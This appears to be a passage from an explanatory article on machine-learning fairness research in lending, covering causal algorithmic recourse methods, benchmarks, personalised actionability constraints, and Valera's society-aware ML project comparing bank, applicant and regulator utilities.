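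The researchers offer two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. Both assume that the bank knows the causal graph and that there are no hidden common causes. The first also assumes that each feature is some unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over the many functions that could fit the data, using a technique called a Gaussian process, and so produces a range of possible results for this particular applicant. It then chooses the cheapest action for which

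average predicted score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation

where 0.5 is the bank's threshold and γ sets the safety margin. A larger γ makes success more likely but asks more of the applicant.

The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses a neural network to estimate the action's average effect on people who match the applicant on the features the action would leave unchanged. The bank needs to know less, but the advice has to suit a whole group, so the individual usually has to make a bigger change.

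The table shows results from a simulated loan market with seven variables. Each cell gives the share of recommendations that would really have led to approval, then the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, 15.8 | 100%, 11.0 | 100%, 15.2 |
| One fitted linear model | 19%, 15.4 | 80%, 11.0 | 94%, 15.6 |
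| Gaussian process | 100%, 18.0 | 100%, 11.7 | 100%, 16.3 |
| Similar people | 94%, 23.7 | 95%, 12.0 | 100%, 17.9 |

The linear model's 19% success rate shows the risk a bank takes when it relies on one fitted set of equations. The smallest recommended change takes the applicant only just over the threshold, so a small error in the equations can leave them short. The Gaussian process avoids this but requires a somewhat larger change. In a smaller simulation where its assumption about noise did not hold, its success rate fell to 95%, while the method based on similar people reached 100%.

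These tests gave every method the correct causal graph, which a real bank may not have. Researchers are still working on that problem, as the title of *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) indicates.

Another difficulty is that ten actionable features give about a thousand combinations to consider for each applicant, and each combination needs its own search. In 2024 Majumdar and Valera introduced CARMA, which trains neural networks to predict which features an applicant should act on and by how much. Once the bank has trained them, it no longer has to run a separate search for each person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) explains that CARMA needs a causal graph and data but not the exact equations. It approximates those with a causal normalising flow, the same kind of network that Majumdar and colleagues used to study loan terms. The original version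 doesn't check whether the resulting profile is realistic, so the 2026 paper adds a penalty for implausible profiles.

### Unequal effort

A bank can predict equally well for two groups and still leave refused applicants in one of them much further from approval. Suppose it lends to everyone who earns at least €30,000, and this rule perfectly separates good borrowers from bad. Incomes in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of €30,000, but the standard deviation is €5,000 in group A and €10,000 in group B. The bank approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. But refused applicants fall short by about €4,000 on average in group A and €8,000 in group B.

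This example is adapted from *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020), which Valera co-authored. The paper defines recourse as fair between groups if the least effort refused applicants need to reverse the decision is the same on average in each group. It also gives a stricter test for individuals, since equal averages can hide unequal treatment. Earlier work compared applicants' distances to the threshold, which gives the wrong answer when one change brings about others. For instance, if a pay rise leads to more savings in one group than in the other, applicants from the two groups at the same distance need different amounts of effort.

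Fair recourse doesn't ensure fair predictions either. A bank could refuse far more people in one group than in another even if refused applicants in both groups needed the same average effort to get approved, so it has to check the two kinds of fairness separately. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the remedy may sometimes be subsidies or tax breaks for the disadvantaged group rather than a change by the bank. That seems right for the income example, where the bank's rule makes no errors and the unequal effort comes from the incomes themselves.

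### Objections to recourse

Some critics doubt that statements about features can guide people's lives. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that such statements assume, among other things, that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Causal recourse answers part of this objection because it models actions and their effects. But Karimi and colleagues leave to later work actions that directly change several features, such as taking a new job, which may both raise a person's salary and reset their length of employment.

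Another assumption is that training data can show how hard one change is compared with another. This is also a problem for causal recourse, as the doubtful comparison between a $10,000 rise and $5,000 of savings shows. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues accept in their survey that technical work alone can't define effort. A bank can offer the applicant several different options to choose from, which helps if at least one of them is suitable.

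Barocas and colleagues also point out that changing a feature can affect other parts of the applicant's life. A better-paid job might help with the loan but leave less time to care for a parent. To account for this, the bank would have to ask about the applicant's private life or guess, and both are hard to reconcile with respect for their autonomy. The bank also has considerable power over what to recommend, and could favour changes that suit its own business. Disclosing more would limit that power but also reveal more of a model that the bank may want to keep secret.

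The advice also assumes that the model stays the same. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods designed to withstand changes in the model. They generated advice for a neural network trained on one set of German credit records, then checked it against a network trained on another. Depending on the method, between 34% and 100% of the advice worked with both networks. A bank could solve this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would bear the cost if the advice turned out to be wrong.

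An action can win approval without making repayment any more likely. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) raise this objection to Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's method by name in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. The applicant in the salary example could borrow $5,000 from relatives, deposit it and get the loan without being any better able to repay it. König and colleagues would recommend only actions that improve the real outcome, and would design the bank's model to stay accurate after people have acted. An applicant who improved would then also be accepted, provided the causal knowledge was correct.

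An applicant whom the bank wrongly judged unreliable has nothing to improve and needs only a way to change the decision. But approving someone who really would default, without improving their chance of repayment, could do harm, so the bank should prefer advice that improves that chance where it can identify such advice. To do so, it must know what causes repayment as well as how the applicant's features affect one another. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models the effects of advice on both features and outcomes, and gives conditions under which the bank's model stabilizes as people respond, but it too assumes a known causal model.

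### How current methods compare

Karimi's group at Waterloo built Recourse Bench to compare 27 methods on the same data and models. Ahmed and colleagues found that no method was best at everything. On the COMPAS data with a linear model, a method based on Wachter and colleagues' proposal changed one feature per person, while two methods designed for robustness, PROBE and ROAR, changed all seven. The seven include age, race and sex, which the benchmark treats as immutable, so PROBE and ROAR appear to have recommended changes that nobody can make.

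Results also depended heavily on the bank's model. The method CFVAE found successful changes for everyone with the linear model but for only 38% with a neural network, and the success rate of another method, LARR, fell from 100% to zero. The methods took from under a second to more than ten minutes to process a batch of up to 50 people, which matters if applicants expect an answer online.

The benchmark includes none of Valera's methods among its 27 and doesn't yet fully support structural causal models, so it can't show whether causal recourse works better than the alternatives. It also measures effort by distance, which Ahmed and colleagues accept is only a substitute for finding out whether people can use the advice.

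## Giving affected people a say in how algorithms are designed

Even when a bank tells refused applicants what to change, it alone decides what its algorithm is for. A loan officer can choose how far to rely on an AI tool, but Langer and Valera (2024) point out that an applicant often has less control over whether the tool evaluates them. European data protection law in principle lets people opt out of fully automated evaluation. Valera also wants the people it affects to help design the algorithm.

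### Valera's public positions

Valera's earlier warnings were about technical mistakes, not about who designs algorithms. In *Ethical ML*, a 2020 lecture in Düsseldorf, she said that certain wrong technical assumptions do serious social harm. In a talk of the same title at Oxford in January 2021, she criticised fairness algorithms whose assumptions fail in practice, because they can amplify the unfairness already in the data. One such assumption, from her work on selective labels, is that a bank's past borrowers represent all applicants.

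She also criticised using nearest counterfactual explanations as recourse, since they leave out cause and effect. This was partly self-criticism, because in 2019 she had helped develop MACE, which finds such explanations. She asked researchers to consider the whole system, from data collection to deployment.

Valera's SAML project began in February 2023. In her proposal, listed as *A society-aware approach for fair algorithms* in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, she also complains that technology owners have dominated the design of ethical algorithms. She adds that critics accuse this work of trying to avoid legally enforceable rules. Her complaint about technology owners fits companies' own ethics programmes better than it fits the research field, where universities and public institutes developed many of the methods, including hers.

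In *Society-centered AI*, a lecture on 21 November 2025, Valera called for a move from owner-centred to society-centred AI, which would build in the values, goals and needs of everyone concerned. She promised few answers, and said that generative AI makes most of the open questions about fairness harder. Valera made the same case in an article in the magazine *EU Research* in autumn 2026. According to its abstract in Saarland University's *Publications*, technology companies should not be the only ones to guide the development of algorithms that support decisions. Valera takes no position on the EU's AI Act or on catastrophic risks from AI in the published summaries of these talks and articles.

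### From the proposal to the results

Valera distinguishes three parties: the owners who design an algorithm, the consumers it affects, and the regulators who set the rules. SAML gives each party a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that party. On a social media platform, for instance, the owner wants profit, users want access to information, and the regulator wants to limit polarisation. The researchers then look for algorithms that offer good compromises, and Valera hopes the parties will discuss these and agree on one.

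Comparing the utilities is difficult because a profit in euros can't be added to a fairness gap in percentage points. COPA, a method by Adrián Javaloy, Antonio Vergari and Valera listed in Saarland University's *Papers Funded by SAML*, replaces each score with a rank among the candidate policies. A policy might be more profitable than 90% of the alternatives and fairer than 40% of them, and users can then decide how much weight to give each rank. However, ranks don't show how large the differences are. If all the policies earn nearly the same, a bank that chooses the least profitable one over the most profitable loses almost no money, even though the rank drops from first to last.

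Valera planned to apply the approach to two problems, unfair decisions about people and polarisation caused by social media recommendations. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to July 2025, describes results on the first problem, including the work on loan terms and language models. Neither it nor the newer summary on Saarland University's *Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML)* reports any results on polarisation. So far the project has concentrated on lending and similar decisions, where the parties' interests are easier to quantify than on a social network.

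The project has also produced tools with wider uses. One of them, DeCaFlow, can estimate some causal effects even when there are hidden common causes, whereas the methods for loan terms and recourse assume there are none. DeCaFlow still needs someone to supply the causal graph.

### Comparing policies by their effects on people

Gupta and colleagues apply the three-party idea to lending, hiring and medical care in *First-See-Then-Design*. Instead of fixing a fairness rule in advance, they calculate how many different policies would affect each party, so that the parties can see the options before they choose. The decision-maker's utility in lending is the bank's expected profit. The decision subject's utility depends on both the decision and the outcome, and for German loans the researchers used these values:

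| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | +10 | −5 |
| Refused | −1 | 0 |

The invented bank approved 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. In group A, 50 of the approved applicants would repay and 10 would default, and the bank refused 10 others who would have repaid. Group A's average utility is therefore (50 × 10 − 10 × 5 − 10 × 1)/100 = 4.4. In group B, 30 of the approved applicants would repay and 10 would default, and the bank refused 15 others who would have repaid, so the average is 2.35.

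A social planner, who stands in for the regulator, judges how utility is distributed between the groups. An egalitarian planner wants to minimize the gap between them, which here is 4.4 − 2.35 = 2.05. A Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible, so considers only group B's utility of 2.35.

If the bank refused everyone, the averages would fall to −0.6 in group A and −0.45 in group B. The egalitarian planner would see a great improvement because the gap would shrink to 0.15, while the Rawlsian planner would see a large loss because both groups would be worse off. A bank is unlikely to refuse everyone, since it would earn nothing, but milder versions of the problem could still occur. The egalitarian comparison includes the bank's profit and the gap between groups but leaves out the applicants' overall welfare. This omission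 fits poorly with SAML's aim of making every party better off.

For each kind of planner, the researchers keep the policies that no other policy beats on profit or fairness without doing worse on the other. These policies form the Pareto front, from which the parties are supposed to choose. On the German data, a bank with separate rules for men and women could satisfy the Rawlsian planner while keeping about 98% of its maximum profit. Closing the egalitarian gap completely would leave it with less than 75%. The policies that best combined accuracy and equality of opportunity covered only a small part of the available range and were often worse than policies chosen directly for their utilities.

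### When random decisions do better

The researchers also tested stochastic policies, in which the probability of approval rises smoothly with the predicted chance of repayment h:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − γ)))

An applicant with h = γ has a 50% chance of approval, and β sets how steeply that chance rises with h. With γ = 0.5 and β = 10, someone with a 60% chance of repaying gets a loan 73% of the time, and someone with a 40% chance gets one 27% of the time. As β grows, the policy approaches an ordinary threshold at γ.

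To see why randomness can help, suppose one threshold rule earns €100,000 with a gap of 4 between the groups, and another earns €60,000 with no gap. A bank that tosses a coin to choose between them earns €80,000 on average, with an expected gap of at most 2. The coin toss is fairer at the same profit if the fairest threshold rule that earns €80,000 has a gap of 3, but pointless if that rule has a gap of 1.

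Gupta and colleagues argue that under the egalitarian view, stochastic policies do better when the decision-maker gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one. Under the Rawlsian view, this also requires the decision-maker's interests to conflict with those of at least one group. They tested this on five datasets. The table shows the egalitarian results on people whose data they had not used to choose the policies. A score of 1 would mean a single policy achieved both the best profit and the best fairness observed.

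| Dataset | Same rule for all: threshold, stochastic | Separate rules: threshold, stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial loans | 0.26, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.87 |
| Artificial hiring | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.63, 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.98, 0.99 |

Stochastic policies helped in most cases, but separate rules for each group usually helped much more. Separate rules require the bank to use a sensitive attribute, which the law may forbid. Under the Rawlsian view, stochastic policies changed the scores by at most 0.02.

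The condition about gains and losses is a serious limitation for lending, because a lender can usually lose more from a default than it can earn in interest. In the German experiment, the researchers set the bank's loss on a default at only 1% of the loan. When they varied the gains and losses on artificial loans, randomness brought no improvement unless the gain from a repaid loan exceeded the loss from a default. The invented bank that earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default would therefore need another reason to randomise, such as learning about applicants it would otherwise refuse.

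Randomness can also affect groups unequally. In one of the German policies with separate rules, one sex faced a nearly fixed threshold, while the other's chance of approval rose much more gradually. Such a policy may narrow the gap in average utility, but it makes the result depend more on luck for one sex than for the other. Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who uses random decisions should explain and justify them and let auditors check them.

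### Asking applicants what they can change

The utilities in these experiments are averages for whole groups, but people's circumstances differ. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Lena Marie Budde, Valera and three colleagues let individual applicants influence the advice they get after a refusal. Applicants can use a hard constraint to rule out changing a feature. For example, a parent who can't work longer hours might say that income is not actionable. A soft constraint marks a feature that the applicant would find difficult to change.

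The bank asks for these constraints before it calculates any advice. It can do so in three ways, each of which yields more information than the last:

- Applicants sort the features into those they can and can't change.
- They also rank the ones they can change by difficulty.
- They give each feature a difficulty score, as in a questionnaire, and mark those they can't change.

The answers set a weight for each feature, and the cost of an action is the weighted sum of the changes it requires. The researchers built this into CARMA, the neural-network method for causal recourse, and called the new version iCARMA. They compared it with an exhaustive search that used the true causal equations. The comparison used simulated loans, and applicants could change at most four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration.

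Advice is valid if following it would reverse the decision, and plausible if the resulting profile is at least as common in the data as the applicant's current one. The exhaustive search gave only plausible advice, whereas iCARMA could trade some plausibility for validity.

| Features the applicant can change | Exhaustive search: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
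| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When applicants could change two features, the exhaustive search found no acceptable advice for almost half of them. iCARMA suggested changes for nearly everyone, but more than half of its suggestions led to unusual profiles. Part of the shortfall comes from the strict definition of plausibility, which rejects uncommon profiles even if a person could reach them. The search did better when the researchers dropped that requirement, although validity still fell as applicants ruled out more features. On data from real loan applicants, ruling out features at random lowered iCARMA's validity from 88% to 75% and its plausibility from 96% to 89%.

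Soft constraints are easier to satisfy. When simulated applicants only ranked the four features, iCARMA's validity stayed above 99%, and the share of applicants advised to change something they found especially hard fell from 85% to between 3% and 4%. But plausibility fell to between 53% and 63%, about the same as the 60% Budde and her colleagues measured when applicants ruled out features at random. They describe the trade-offs as milder than with hard constraints, which is true of validity but not of plausibility. Someone who ranks a feature last because they can't change it may still be advised to change it.

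Ignoring personal constraints can hide unfairness between groups. In another simulation, the researchers assigned race at random, so that it had no effect on income or any other feature. They then made white applicants much more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while the others could mostly change only the amount or duration of the loan. Advice became harder to follow and less plausible for non-white applicants, especially women. The researchers built this disparity into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common such disparities are. But an audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed it.

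The researchers drew the preferences at random instead of collecting them from real people. They write that real feedback is essential before anyone uses the system. They also suggest that governments could share the burden when an applicant has no workable option. Applicants normally have little reason to misstate their constraints, because misstating them would get them worse advice, but public help would give some of them a reason to exaggerate.

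Real people did take part in an online experiment by Uth, Valera and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions*. The 255 participants imagined that a bank had refused them a loan, and ranked the features behind the decision by how easily they could act on them. Each participant then saw all five conditions:

- advice about the feature they had ranked as most actionable
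- advice about their second choice
- advice about the feature they had ranked as least actionable
- advice about a random feature
- no explanation

Any explanation was better than none. Participants reacted more favourably to personalised advice than to advice about a random feature, judging the process fairer and the bank more attractive. But matching the advice more closely to their ranking had only small positive effects, mainly on how attractive they found the bank.

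This complicates the case for personalisation, because the bank seems to gain most of the goodwill by asking, whether or not it uses the answer well. A bank could collect rankings, recommend something the applicant can hardly do, and still look fairer than one that never asked. Uth and colleagues warn against offering such "superficial control". The experiment measured reactions to an imagined refusal, so a good match might matter much more to people who had to carry out the advice.

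### Who sets the utilities

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta and colleagues set the utilities themselves. They took the values for German loans from earlier research, and chose those for hiring partly so that neither side's interests would dominate. They say the numbers are illustrations, and that their conclusions about stochastic policies depend on general features of the utilities rather than exact values. They also repeated the German test with a larger benefit for women who get a loan and repay it, and found the same pattern.

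But the choice of policy does depend on the values. With the values in the table above, a loan is better on average than a refusal for anyone with more than a 31% chance of repaying. If a default cost the borrower 20 instead of 5, perhaps because it meant losing a home, the threshold would be 65%. A regulator using the first set of values would therefore encourage some loans that are harmful under the second. An applicant who has been through a default may well know better than a researcher which set is closer to the truth.

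The same question arises for fairness over time. One of SAML's methods finds a policy that guides the population towards a fair state while maximising the owner's utility, but someone has to define that state beforehand. The social planner is a formula, so a real regulator would first have to decide whether an egalitarian or a Rawlsian formula expresses what the law requires or the public wants.

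Modelling an applicant's interests is different from consulting the applicant, and the project's researchers largely accept this. Gupta and colleagues write that people may dispute the utilities or estimate them badly. They call for participatory design, in which those affected help to make the choices, and for tests of how much the results depend on the utilities chosen. They think the model should be used to prepare for a discussion, by showing each party what it would gain or lose under every policy. This would help applicants, who otherwise have no way to check a bank's claim that a fairer policy would be too expensive.

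SAML has not yet published a case in which applicants, a lender and a regulator used these tools to agree on a policy. The 255 participants in the loan experiment ranked features but had no say in the rule used to refuse them loans. Even after such a discussion, the lender would still own the algorithm and could ignore the outcome unless a regulator or a contract required the lender to follow it.
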